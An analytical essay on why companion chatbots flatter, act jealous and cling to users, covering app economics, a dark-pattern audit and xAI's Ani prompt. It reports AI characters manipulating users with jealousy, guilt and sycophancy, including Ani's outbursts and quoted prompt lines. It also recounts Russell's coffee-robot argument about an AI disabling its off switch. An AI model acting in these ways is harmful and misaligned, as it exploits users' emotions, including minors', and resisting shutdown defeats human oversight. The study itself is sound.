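# Commercial incentives to build flattery, jealousy and attachment into companion AI

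## The argument that nobody would build human flaws into AI

Companion AI is chatbot software that people use for a continuing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose, and some people use a general-purpose assistant instead. Some chatbots on the market flatter their users, act jealous, claim to need them and object when they try to leave. These traits would count as flaws in a person, and they have no obvious use in software. The question is how far companies choose them because they make money, and how far they arise by accident.

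According to a well-known argument, these traits should hardly exist, because machines will have human vices only if people build them in, and nobody sensible would do that. On this view, engineers would also notice and remove any vice that slipped in by mistake. The argument comes from the dispute about whether very capable AI might try to seize power. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, gave its best-known version in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece published in Scientific American in September 2019.

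### The 2019 debate

Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, and argue that it does not supply the goal itself. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it. Among primates, intelligence also helped individuals gain rank, so people tend to conflate intelligence with the urge to dominate. Other intelligent animals suggest that intelligence does not require that urge. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans live largely alone. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct of their own, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

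LeCun had already said something similar in *Inside the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), where he saw no reason to expect a self-preservation instinct in robots "unless we build it into them". He added that robots may have empathy, because people will build it in so that the machines can deal with humans properly. So he expected designers to pick the useful parts of human emotion and leave out the rest.

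When LeCun posted the 2019 article, a long public exchange followed in the comments. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, answered with a toy problem. A robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the reward is R and the chance of being switched off before the coffee arrives is p, leaving the person alone is worth (1 − p)R on average and pressing the button is worth R. The best policy is therefore to press the button whenever p is above zero, even if nobody has built in hatred, ambition or fear of death.

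LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. An objective is the quantity that a system works to maximise, and a safeguard term is a part of it that penalises harm. In the coffee problem, any penalty larger than pR for disabling the person makes the robot leave the button alone. LeCun also thought one would have to be "rather incompetent" to have no way of adding terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. He compared such a machine to a car without brakes, which would kill people but which he saw no reason for anyone to build.

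Russell's side accepted that a penalty would fix the toy problem but doubted that designers could write down every penalty the real world requires. Richard Mallah, another participant, added that people have strong incentives to make money from AI before they have got it sufficiently right.

LeCun then pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He saw this as the normal process of companies correcting side effects as they emerge. Russell thought it proved the opposite case, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours a day, and the system still belonged to a corporation built to maximise profit. Each had a point, since Facebook did change the objective, but only after using it for years. This one episode shows little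 about how a company behaves when a correction would cost it money.

### Foresight, motive and correction

The claim that nobody would build a flaw into AI depends on three premises, any of which can be false on its own: designers can foresee the flaw (foresight), nobody has a reason to want it (motive), and somebody will remove it once it appears, because removing it is easy (correction).

LeCun thought he and Russell might agree that people cannot predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must stay open to change. His argument therefore depends mostly on correcting problems rather than foreseeing them.

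Two predictions from 2015 describe today's companion AI rather closely. Both were answers to a question about machines that think, which the website Edge had put to a large group of thinkers. In *Will Thinking Machines Evolve To Be As Wonderful As Dogs?*, the evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse (2015) compared internet content to processed food, since in both cases whatever sells survives and its makers copy it with small variations. He expected human preferences to shape thinking machines in the same way. People dislike a know-it-all, so machines that nag would lose out to machines that admire their owners' abilities and share their opinions. In his example, when the police stop an owner for speeding, the machine blames the police and apologises for having played fast music.

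The neuroscientist Kate Jeffery's *In Our Own Image* (2015) gives a different reason to expect jealousy in machines. She argued that machines that work among people will have to recognise emotions and respond to them, and that to do so they will need a full set of their own, including rage and jealousy. Designers could program in restraint, but she thought people would soon learn to remove the limits to gain an advantage over others.

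The essays by Nesse and Jeffery show that these traits were foreseeable, though not that the people who later built companion apps foresaw them. Neither writer expected foresight to prevent the traits. Both assumed that somebody would want the flaw, contrary to the premise that nobody would have a motive to build it.

*Should we fear AI?* (2015), a post on the personal blog SelfAwarePatterns, makes a commercial case that few would have a motive to build human flaws into AI. It grants that some researcher will build an AI with animal emotions just to see if it works, but expects such systems to have little market appeal. In the discussion below the post, SelfAwarePatterns adds that it is hard to imagine an engineer finding a survival instinct useful in a hospital or navigation system. This seems right for those systems, but customers of a companion AI are paying for the relationship itself,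 and they may find a character who never minds their absence a poor partner. Whether jealousy sells is an empirical question that the general argument from market appeal cannot settle.

LeCun's own remarks about business support the same conclusion. Soon after joining Facebook, he told the NYU Center for Data Science that the company needed to give each user a "digital best friend" that understood the user's aspirations, interests and desires, in order to know what was likely to interest them. In an Axios interview, *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, he was asked about a trading program that does harm while maximising returns. He replied that most companies are working for neither good nor evil, "they're just maximizing profits", and that rules and laws keep them in check and would do the same for AI. Taken literally, this supports only a conditional version of the motive premise, that companies will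 leave out a flaw if it loses them money or if the law forbids it. It gives no reason to expect them to leave out a flaw that is legal and profitable.

The argument also assumes that flaws would be easy to correct. Michael Shermer (2017), in *Apocalypse A.I.*, made the popular case that AI develops gradually, leaving plenty of time to build in fail-safes. He quoted Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who asked whether people would not notice a machine takeover and turn the computers off. Russell, in his own Scientific American article, objected that a superintelligent machine would have thought of the off switch too. A companion chatbot is in no position to resist its makers, and removing a trait may take only an afternoon's work. But the people who would have to order that work may be earning more because of the trait. The argument holds only if a fix is technically simple and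 somebody will make it.

Companion apps test motive and correction, but they don't resolve most of the 2019 dispute, which concerned dominance and machines far more capable than people. A jealous chatbot is no evidence that a superintelligence would seek power, and it has no bearing on Russell's coffee robot. One could also argue in LeCun's defence that companies may tolerate a clingy character because the stakes look low, and would take more care over anything that might kill their own staff and customers. The apps can show how reliable it is to assume that no company would build something foolish when doing so might be profitable.

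### How a companion chatbot works

A companion AI runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on an enormous body of human writing to predict what text comes next. Further training teaches it to hold a conversation. The persona is the character it plays, with a name, a history and a temperament. One model can play many personas, such as a patient tutor for one customer and a possessive girlfriend for another.

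The company that runs the app sets the persona largely through a system prompt, which is a set of hidden instructions, usually in ordinary English, that the model receives before the user types anything. The system prompt is probably the easiest place to change a trait, because an employee can add or delete a sentence in minutes without retraining the model.

A reward model is a second program that developers train to score the chatbot's replies. Commonly, people compare pairs of replies or click a thumbs-up, and the reward model learns to predict which replies they will prefer. Developers then use the scores to adjust the chatbot towards high-scoring replies, or have it draft several replies and send the one that scores highest. If people tend to prefer praise, the reward model will score praise highly, whether or not it is deserved. Researchers call such flattery (praise or agreement beyond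 what the facts warrant) sycophancy.

*Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2016) answers a post in which LeCun had said that a machine takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once. It quotes Russell on how a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its designers asked. When a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, it will often push the other variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result can be very bad. For example, if a companion app's objective includes minutes of conversation but not the user's sleep, nothing in the objective protects the user's sleep.

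Companies also choose between versions of a product with A/B tests, in which they give different versions to random groups of users and compare what the groups do. The usual measures are engagement, meaning how much people use the product in minutes, messages or visits, and retention, the share of users who stay over a given period. Because users are assigned at random, a large enough difference between the groups is good evidence that the version caused it. The test doesn't show why a version did better, so a team can release the winner without knowing that it succeeded by making people feel guilty.

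### Four origins of a trait

Suppose a companion AI called Juno keeps sending its users the message "Who were you with last night?" This behavior could have arisen in at least four ways.

Juno's jealousy may be a written trait, one the company adds by explicit instruction. In that case, an employee has typed into the system prompt that Juno gets upset when the user spends time with other people. The instructions for Ani, a companion character from Elon Musk's company xAI, are a real example.

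The trait may be user-made, meaning that a user or a character's creator asked for it. Suppose the app lets customers write and share characters. One customer describes Juno as possessive and publishes her, and thousands of strangers chat with her. The company didn't write Juno's description, but it built the tool and decides which characters to promote.

A selected trait is one that nobody wrote but that training or testing favoured because it scored well. Suppose the developers train Juno on which messages get the quickest answers. Suspicious questions get quick answers, so after several rounds of training Juno asks many of them, which the developers may not have expected. Nesse described this route in 2015. OpenAI's April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model is a real case, though the trait was flattery rather than jealousy.

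Last, the trait may be inherited, meaning that the model picked it up from the human text it learned from. No instruction mentions jealousy and no test has rewarded it. When a user tells Juno about a date with somebody else, the model replies as a wounded partner because many novels and forum posts continue the conversation that way. The 2019 argument emphasizes natural selection and doesn't address this route. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) makes a similar argument from biology about current chatbots. Living things have drives because they must keep themselves going, he argues, while language models produce outputs for others and take their goals from users' prompts. But he also holds that models absorb human values from human-generated text, which he considers a reason for optimism. The same text is full of human faults, and a model can presumably reproduce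 a jealous scene without having any drive behind it.

Real cases will often combine several of these origins. The system prompt "you are the user's girlfriend" doesn't mention jealousy, but it may be enough to make the model imitate jealous partners in its training text, and training with a reward model may then strengthen that behavior. A user can't tell which of the four origins produced a jealous message, because the message looks the same in every case.

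### How an accident becomes a choice

A company can discover a trait it never planned and decide to keep it. A kept trait is one that the company knows about and leaves in place, whatever its origin. In the invented case, Juno's question begins as a by-product of training. An analyst then notices that users who receive it stay subscribed for longer, and the support desk passes on complaints that it is upsetting people. A manager reads both reports and changes nothing. The question got into the product by accident, but from then on it is there because the manager decided to leave it. Nesse's snack foods are a fair comparison, since a factory can deliberately produce a recipe every day even if someone first made it by mistake.

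Showing that a company kept a trait, or chose it from the start, takes evidence from inside the company or close to it. The most direct evidence is an instruction, such as a system prompt that tells the model to act jealous. This shows who put the jealousy there but not why, since the writer may have wanted money or may just have thought it made the character livelier. Internal metrics show what the company was trying to raise. If the staff responsible for Juno's personality are judged only on retention, that is a reason to suspect a commercial motive, but it doesn't establish the motive for any single trait. Test results are stronger evidence, because they can show that the company compared Juno with and without the question, saw the difference in retention, and then shipped the version with it.

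A decision made after a warning is perhaps the most telling, because the company can no longer claim ignorance. Once employees, researchers or users have described the harm to the people in charge, leaving the trait alone is their choice. Their motive may still be unclear. Customers may have asked for the trait, or managers may fear that removing it would distress people who have grown attached to the character as it is. The test also misses some cases because it depends on what the company knows. A company that never measures the effect of Juno's question, and never asks its users about it, cannot have kept the trait in this sense, however much the question earns.

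## How emotional displays earn money for companion apps

How much Juno's jealous question is worth to the company depends on how the app charges. An emotional display earns money only if it changes what the user does and the company has a way to charge for that change. A user who believes that a character misses him may keep his subscription for another month or buy her a present. He may also just talk for longer, which raises the company's computing costs and brings in revenue only if the app carries advertisements, so a needy character can lose a company money.

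### Who pays, and how much

Most people who use companion apps pay nothing. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) cites research by the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io that found fewer than 5% subscribe. But spending is growing quickly. The analytics firm Appfigures counted 337 companion apps with revenue in mid-2025. Users spent $82 million on them in the first half of that year, 64% more than a year earlier, and revenue per download rose from $0.52 in 2024 to $1.18. The top tenth of apps earned 89% of the money. Romantic and adult apps alone earned $162.8 million in the first half of 2026. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that companion apps as a whole earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as in the same quarter of 2023. These totals cover different sets of apps,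 so they are not directly comparable.

Character.AI, where people chat with characters that other users have written, has had to disclose more than its competitors because it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, told the court in a sworn declaration that the service had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it (reported in Rijo 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). In August 2026 it took $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, or about 44 cents per monthly user. The paid tier costs $9.99 a month, so the subscription income equals roughly 280,000 full-price subscriptions, or about 2.3% of users.

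Users spent two hours a day on Character.ai, yet the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Lawsuits caused part of the trouble, but Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company said its business was unsustainable even without them.

Grok, xAI's general-purpose assistant, also offers companion characters. Chowdhry, in *SpaceX*, reports figures from the stock-market filing of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Grok had about 117 million monthly users in March 2026, and about 1.9 million people, or 1.6% of that number, paid for its SuperGrok tiers. Subscriptions to Grok and the social network X together brought in about $365 million in 2025, a total that includes far more than companions.

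Grok's share of daily US chatbot-app users rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in the year to January 2026. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini*, links the rise partly to features aimed at men, including an anime companion that will take part in sexual fantasies. It is unclear how much the companions contributed, because downloads roughly doubled around the turn of the year, as news broke that Grok would undress people in images. Kantrowitz expects that AI companies will find it harder to hold back such characters once they report to shareholders every quarter.

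### Subscriptions

Under a flat monthly fee, a simple formula gives what a subscriber is worth to the company:

value of a subscriber = (monthly price − monthly running cost) ÷ monthly churn

Churn is the share of subscribers who cancel in a month. If it is 10%, the average subscriber stays for 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10 months, which is 1 divided by the churn. The formula multiplies the company's monthly margin per subscriber by this average stay. It assumes constant churn and leaves out app-store commissions and the cost of acquiring the subscriber.

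A hypothetical app charges $20 a month and pays $0.10 for each hour of chat. A subscriber who chats for 30 hours a month costs $3 to serve and leaves $17, so at 10% monthly churn that subscriber is worth $170. If the company makes the character needier and use rises to 45 hours while churn stays at 10%, the subscriber's value falls to $155, because the company pays for 15 more hours of chat a month without earning more. If churn also drops to 8%, the value rises to about $194. In this example, the change increases the subscriber's value only if churn falls below about 9.1%.

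Under a flat fee, a companion app earns more when users are attached enough to keep subscribing, but not when they merely chat for longer. The ideal subscriber rarely uses the app but feels too attached to cancel. People who use an app a lot are probably less likely to leave it, which may be one reason companies watch conversation time so closely (xAI has a measure called "user active seconds"). If so, conversation time is only a proxy for loyalty, and a company that increased it without increasing loyalty would be worse off.

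An estimate of $0.10 an hour is probably too high for a large service. According to PYMNTS, Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, about $7 million a month. If all 12 million monthly users chatted for two hours every day, computing would cost about one cent an hour. The true figure must be higher, since many monthly users do not open the app daily, but it could easily be a few cents. At one cent an hour, the 15 extra hours would lower the subscriber's value by only $1.50, while a fall in churn from 10% to 8% would add almost $50. Cheaper computing strengthens the commercial case for attachment and makes a talkative character less expensive to run.

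The formula doesn't show whether neediness lowers churn, and some customers will presumably find a clinging character tiresome. If churn in the example rose to 11%, the subscriber would be worth about $141, less than before the change. Character.AI's monthly subscription income rose from about $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026, which Adams attributed to "increased marketing and other efforts". The declaration includes no subscriber count, so an outsider can't work out how much of the growth came from people staying longer.

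### Gifts, currency and paid intimacy

Many apps also sell their own currency, which users spend on clothes or presents for the character, or on extra scenes and pictures. These purchases add to the revenue from the monthly price. If the needy character in the example persuades the average subscriber to spend $5 a month on gifts, that subscriber is worth $205 even if churn stays at 10%. Spending of $1.50 a month would cover the cost of the additional chat. A company that sells gifts can therefore profit from neediness even if subscribers don't stay any longer.

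Selling gifts also removes the limit that a flat fee sets on what each user can pay, so an app can earn much more from someone who has fallen in love with their companion than from a casual user.

*月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, describes how the app Enjoy-AI Town makes money from users' relationships with its characters. The app has two currencies. Coins buy food, gifts and items made by other users, and this spending counts towards intimacy with a character. Hearts unlock story chapters and the main interactions. A subscription makes relationship levels rise faster.

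Enjoy-AI Town earned about $91,000 in November 2025 and $3.01 million in the thirty days to 28 November 2026. About 86% of the $3.01 million came from the United States. Revenue rose 375% from the previous thirty days and downloads rose 74%, so most of the increase came from higher spending per download. The company made free coins harder to earn in August 2026, but revenue still grew from $533,000 that month to $725,000 in October.

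Affection explains only part of this success. Huxiu attributes it largely to the app also being a life-simulation game, in which a player can start as a vagrant and become a billionaire, acquiring property and pets. The figures do show that an app that charges for intimacy can grow very fast, even while its characters muddle their memories and repeat themselves.

### Advertising

Advertising ties a company's income directly to how long users chat. Each hour of chat with a free user brings in some ad income and costs something in computing. If the ad income is higher than the computing cost, longer chats are profitable by themselves. Otherwise, every additional hour loses money, and a devoted free user costs the company more than one who gets bored and leaves.

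The table extends the illustrative example, keeping the running cost at $0.10 an hour. The ordinary character gets 30 hours of use, with 10% churn.

| How the app earns | Ordinary character | Needy character, 45 hours, churn still 10% | Needy character, 45 hours, churn down to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 monthly fee | $170 | $155 | $194 |
| $20 monthly fee, plus $5 of gifts if the character is needy | $170 | $205 | $256 |
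| Free, with advertising worth $0.15 an hour | $15 | $22.50 | $28 |
| Free, with advertising worth $0.05 an hour | −$15 | −$22.50 | −$28 |

Character.AI seems to have been in the position described in the last row. It introduced advertising in mid-2025, and its monthly advertising income grew from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, a little over a third of its average monthly computing bill. The comparison is rough because the bill also covers paying subscribers and may include training new models. But on these numbers, an extra hour with a free user probably cost the company more than it earned. A character that kept free users talking therefore made commercial sense only if some of them later subscribed, or if advertising rates eventually caught up with computing costs. The fivefold growth in advertising income gave the company some reason to expect the second.

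Some firms now place advertisements inside the conversation. According to Rijo's explainer, the start-up Kontext raised $10 million for this in April 2025, and the advertising company Taboola opened a similar service to outside chatbot developers in June 2026. A recommendation during a chat with a trusted companion may well be worth more to an advertiser than a banner. If so, the strength of users' attachment would affect advertising prices as well as the hours users spend chatting. This business is still small. The research firm EMARKETER expects more than 80% of US spending on AI advertising in 2026 to go to advertisements that run next to AI content, outside the chat.

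### Conversation data

Users confide in characters they trust, and the company keeps the conversations. It can use them to train better models or choose advertisements. LeCun's "digital best friend" at Facebook had a similar purpose. Income from conversation data is the hardest kind to trace because companies seldom sell conversations openly.

Character.AI's bankruptcy put a rough price on what users confide to its characters. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports an opening bid of $10 million for the app and its user data. State attorneys general, who objected to the sale, claim that the data include chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Even if the whole bid had been for the data, it would have come to less than 48 cents per American account. The same bidder later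 won the auction with an offer of over $32 million, but *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's announcement, states that this also paid for the brand, the apps and the AI models. The resale value of a person's confidences looks small compared with a subscription at $9.99 a month, but they may be worth more to a company that keeps using them to make its characters more engaging.

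### The Trinity College Dublin audit

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines, screen by screen, how companion apps get from a display of feeling to a payment, which revenue figures don't show. The team, based mainly at Trinity College Dublin, listed more than 130 companion apps and chose the five with the most users among those built around simulated relationships and customisable characters: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

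The researchers used a walk-through, following a script to go through each app and recording what appeared. In the first round, a team member opened an account and created a character. In the second, the same person tried every feature available before subscribing, including the settings, shops and mini-games, and sent the character a few messages. In the third, the tester bought a small amount of in-app currency, subscribed, and then went through the steps for cancelling the subscription. The tester also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. Two researchers independently annotated the second and third rounds for each app, then met to merge their notes.

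The researchers looked for dark patterns, among other things, which they define as interfaces that manipulate a user's choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense. They recorded 87 that involved information, such as missing details about what a subscription includes or claims that a character has "infinite" memory. Another 100 involved how the apps present choices. More than half of these made one option more prominent than the other, typically with a large button for subscribing and a small cross for declining. A further 89 fitted neither group, and the annotators disagreed about these twice as often as on average.

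Some companion apps use the user's relationship with a character in their sales pitches and rewards. Paradot told the user that the character was forming memories, and when the user clicked to see them, the app first showed a pitch for an upgrade. Replika, Linky and Paradot have levels that measure the user's relationship with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as greater intimacy. They also give out currency for the first visit of each day. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video ad whenever the user opens a chat.

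Replika shows the companion's animated figure behind its subscription screens, and the figure responds warmly when the user buys something for it. This is perhaps the most direct link between a display of feeling and a payment in the audit. It is less clear whether this harms anyone. People who give a present generally hope for thanks, and a character that accepted a gift without any would be a poor product. But the thanks also reward the user for spending, and they cost the company almost nothing. The annotators could not agree whether a character's thank-you message after a purchase counts as a dark pattern.

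The team also made 171 annotations of anthropomorphism, meaning features that present the character as human. The most common kind, with 61 cases, presented the character as having inner states such as emotions or desires. Another 46 presented it as acting physically in the real world, for example by proposing to go out for coffee. Characters claimed a bond with the user very soon after the first exchange. When a tester said they were about to delete the app, most characters replied with sadness or asked why.

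Rauh and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their audit. They studied five apps as a new user would see them in November 2025, and these products change quickly. The tester signed up as a man interested in women, and users with other profiles might see different material. The test was also too short to reach the higher relationship levels, so it missed whatever they unlock. The counts are a poor guide to which app is worst. Replika had 26 information-flow patterns and Linky 14, but annotators have more to mark in an app with more screens, and a missing price and a misleading claim about a character's feelings are not equally serious. The audit did not measure how users responded or what any feature earned.

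The paper also cannot establish intent, because its definition of a dark pattern applies "regardless of designer intent". Of the 171 cases of anthropomorphism, 67 were in the interface, 84 were in text or images that a model generated, and 20 could have come from either. It is still reasonable to infer that the interface features were deliberate. Someone at Replika designed a diary in which the character records what it did while the user was away, and someone at Paradot decided to represent affection as points. Court documents filed in Texas in December 2024 describe programmed pauses and typing indicators at Character.AI, which were also design choices.

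The audit is good evidence that these companies deliberately built ways to charge for a relationship. It is much weaker evidence that they chose the emotions that make people want to pay, because a tester using the app can't tell whether a company wrote the model's sad replies, selected for them, or inherited them from the model it built on.

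## Jealousy and neediness written into companion characters

Ani, a character in xAI's Grok app, is one of the few companions whose emotions outsiders can trace to written instructions, because hers became public. xAI launched her in July 2025 as a 22-year-old anime girlfriend for paying users. Desmarais reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok releases two new ‘AI companions,’ including an anime girlfriend* that she could strip to her underwear on command and had an "affection system" that responded to the user's choices in conversation. In the same week, MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* described her as possessive.

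Grok's website later exposed the prompts behind several of its characters, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. In February 2026, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin quoted Ani's instructions in the Washington Post article *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, drawing on the site's source code, which the newspaper had obtained and verified. Someone working for xAI had written jealousy into the instructions explicitly. One line reads "You are EXTREMELY JEALOUS", and others describe Ani as possessive of the user, expecting undivided adoration and shouting expletives when jealous.

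The Post printed only a few lines, but longer, unofficial copies are in circulation. *Grok Companion Extracted Params*, an undated file that cyoungberg posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, contains settings for Grok's companions. *xAI Ani System Prompt* reproduces the text that the model received. The jealousy lines in both copies match the ones the Post verified, which is a good reason to trust the rest but doesn't prove that it is authentic.

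### From instruction to reply

Ani's prompt opens with a mild character. She grew up in a tiny town with a small dog named Dominus, prefers quiet nights to parties, and talks to the user as if they had just met. A later passage makes her the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE" girlfriend in a codependent relationship, and the jealousy lines follow. The two parts fit together poorly. If the user is rude, Ani should be cold and distant according to one passage and shout expletives according to the other. Perhaps somebody added the jealous passage to a finished draft. Deleting a few lines would still leave a complete character, so xAI did not need to make Ani jealous.

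The heading above the jealousy lines is an instruction not to mention them unless asked. The same wording appears above the notes on Ani's tone and clothes, so it is probably a general device to stop the model from reciting its instructions rather than a way to hide the jealousy.

The model generates Ani's jealous remarks itself, since the prompt contains none. When the user writes something, the app sends the model the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message, and the model continues in character. If the user mentions dinner with a colleague, the model has to identify an occasion for jealousy and produce a jealous reply, and it learned to do both from human writing. So even Ani's jealousy comes partly from that writing. xAI chose the trait from everything the model can imitate and made it stronger.

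A Grok user named Carlos described the result to the New York Times reporter Conger, in *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*. Carlos, who had been talking to Ani four or five times a day, told her that he was married and did not want future conversations to be intimate. He said she "went berserk", swearing at him and expressing jealousy, and that reminding her she was an AI only made things worse. This is almost exactly the behaviour specified in the prompt. But the account is one man's memory of one conversation, and it can't show how the same model would have replied without the jealousy lines.

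Carlos deleted his chat history, which erased Ani's memory of him, and now talks to her less often. Her jealousy might have been meant to keep him talking to her, but in his case it seems to have had the opposite effect.

### The affection score

Ani's settings also include a "romance meter" from 0 to 100. After an exchange, the app sends a language model a separate request to assess how the user treated Ani and return a change in the score. The score puts the relationship into one of five states, and each state adds a line about Ani's voice to the system prompt for her next replies.

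| State | Score | Instruction for Ani's voice |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0–5 | A bit sad and downhearted |
| Neutral | 6–35 | Happy, curious, interested in the user |
| Interested | 35–60 | Soft and light-hearted |
| Attracted | 61–75 | Velvety; expects better compliments and sometimes more attention |
| Intimate | 76–100 | Sexy; open to sexual topics; the user should be more attentive |

The two unofficial copies support each other here. The voice instruction is only a placeholder in cyoungberg's file. *xAI Ani System Prompt* has the exact line for the neutral state, and the Chinese translation below it has the line for the interested state, apparently because whoever copied the text did so when Ani was at two different scores.

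The scoring rules reward flirting more than time spent talking. In the early stage, a greeting earns one point, ordinary conversation none, talking about one's hardships and dreams one to three, and a light romantic comment five to ten, depending on how sincere it sounds. Three very sincere romantic comments or thirty greetings would take a user from 6 points to 36, enough for the interested state. In the next stage, romantic comments earn six to twelve points, greetings earn nothing, and repetition loses points. In the last stage, sexual compliments and topics earn the most, at five to ten points. Rudeness lowers the score in every stage.

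The file also locks a change of outfit, labelled "Hot", until the user reaches level 3. Level 3 takes 200 experience points, more than the meter's maximum, so the levels must add up in some other way the file doesn't explain. Online guides that Conger consulted describe earning points for long conversations, sharing hopes and remembering earlier topics, with racier content at higher levels.

The scoring rules do not mention jealousy. A user loses no points for talking about a rival and gains none for calming Ani down. Jealousy could still raise the score indirectly, since a user who answers an outburst with a declaration of love will probably earn points for the declaration, but nothing in the file suggests that xAI planned this. Ani's neediness does depend on the score. She sounds sad when it is very low and expects more of the user when it is high. The rules include no penalty for staying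 away, which would have been an obvious addition if the designers had mainly wanted daily visits.

### Evidence about xAI's motive

Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that xAI deliberately told Ani to hook users and keep them chatting. The code shows that the instructions were deliberate, but the jealousy lines quoted in the Post include no stated purpose, so the claim that xAI meant to hook users and keep them chatting is the reporters' interpretation.

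The instructions for Grok's other companions support that interpretation better. One calls for a connection that leaves users "breathless and wanting more right now", and another tells the model to add a question or a random story if the conversation stalls. 404 Media quotes this line from the prompt for a conspiracy theorist: "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate." But cyoungberg's file has a "Concise" personality whose instructions rule out follow-up questions, so xAI chose to encourage more conversation with some characters than with others. This does not have to be sinister, since a voice companion that fell silent after every answer would be dull.

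Former employees' accounts of the managers are more suggestive. Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former staff of X and xAI, along with people familiar with Musk's thinking, some of them anonymously. Two of these people said Musk championed a new metric in meeting after meeting, "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend talking with the chatbot. Weeks before Musk left his government post in the spring of 2025, xAI asked staff who shape Grok's replies to sign a waiver agreeing to work with sexual and other disturbing material. Some suspected the company would now produce whatever might attract and keep users. The Daily Beast's *Musk Ordered Staff to Hand Over Biometric Data*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that Musk personally oversaw Ani's development.

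If these accounts are right, the person who pressed for longer conversations also supervised the jealous character. I think this makes a commercial motive quite likely, but the evidence is incomplete.

Nobody the Post quotes connects the metric to the jealousy lines, and no known test compares a jealous Ani with a calmer one. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed request for comment, and xAI did not respond to the New York Times either.

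Bad Rudy, another character from the same company, suggests that comedy may also be a motive. His prompt tells the model to play an insane red panda who insults the user, cries, plays the victim and threatens violence, which looks more like shock comedy than a plan to build attachment. The company may have made Ani jealous because an anime girlfriend with a temper seemed funny. That would explain the capital letters and exclamation marks just as well as a retention strategy would. The two motives are compatible, since people also keep using characters who amuse them.

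Musk's public explanation is harder to reconcile with the prompt, which describes a girlfriend who shouts when the user mentions somebody else. Conger reports that Musk has said the companions will strengthen people's real-life connections and has predicted that they would raise the birth rate.

It is unclear whether Ani still has these instructions, because no later version seems to have become public. The anime companion was still available in early 2026, when Kantrowitz wrote about Grok in Big Technology after the Post's story. xAI could also hear about problems from users, one of whom told Conger that he shared feedback in a private group chat with other Ani users and xAI employees. If the jealousy lines remained after the Post's questions, xAI has chosen to keep the trait it wrote.

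### Jealous characters on request

On many apps the company writes few of the characters, and jealousy appears because users want it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites a Character.AI character named "possessive boyfriend". Anime fans use the word yandere for a lover whose devotion turns obsessive and sometimes violent, and Linky, one of the five apps in the Trinity College audit, has a "Yandere" category. AI Companion Picker's review page *Yandere AI Girlfriend Simulator* recommends a rival app, PolyBuzz, for its yandere filter and rates apps on how well their characters' possessiveness escalates. The page is poor evidence of how many people want such characters, but its publisher evidently thinks enough people search for them to make ranking the apps worthwhile.

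Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* reports that Linky has been downloaded more than 10 million times from Google's app store and had about $700,000 of in-app purchases in a single month. Nobody outside the company can say how much of that spending came from possessive characters. But a platform with a yandere category has noticed the demand for these characters and made them easier to find, which goes beyond hosting what users write.

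These products have a serious defence. Adults read novels about obsessive lovers, and few people think publishers should make the lovers more reasonable. Someone who filters for yandere characters and gets a possessive one has received what she asked for. She can also leave it more easily than she could a possessive man. Alex Cardinell, who founded the companion app Nomi, told Conger that users can withdraw consent "extremely safely by just closing the app".

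Knox and colleagues challenge this defence by arguing that people can want something now and also wish they didn't, like a smoker who would like a cigarette and would also like to quit. A designer who always serves the first wish may work against the second. This seems right, but the objection is broad, since it applies equally to a thriller that keeps someone up late.

A simpler reply is that the defence covers only people who chose the jealousy. Ani's users picked a girlfriend from a short menu, and the instruction for her to be jealous was hidden from them. When Carlos asked for a different relationship, he got an outburst. The defence also assumes that users are adults. Desmarais found that app stores still listed Grok as suitable for ages 12 and up after Ani's launch, and by October 2025 users could reach her by entering a birth year that made them over 18. Knox and colleagues discuss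 a Florida teenager who withdrew from the people around him as his relationship with a possessive Character.AI chatbot intensified, and then killed himself. It is uncertain how far the chatbot's possessiveness contributed to his death.

### What young users describe

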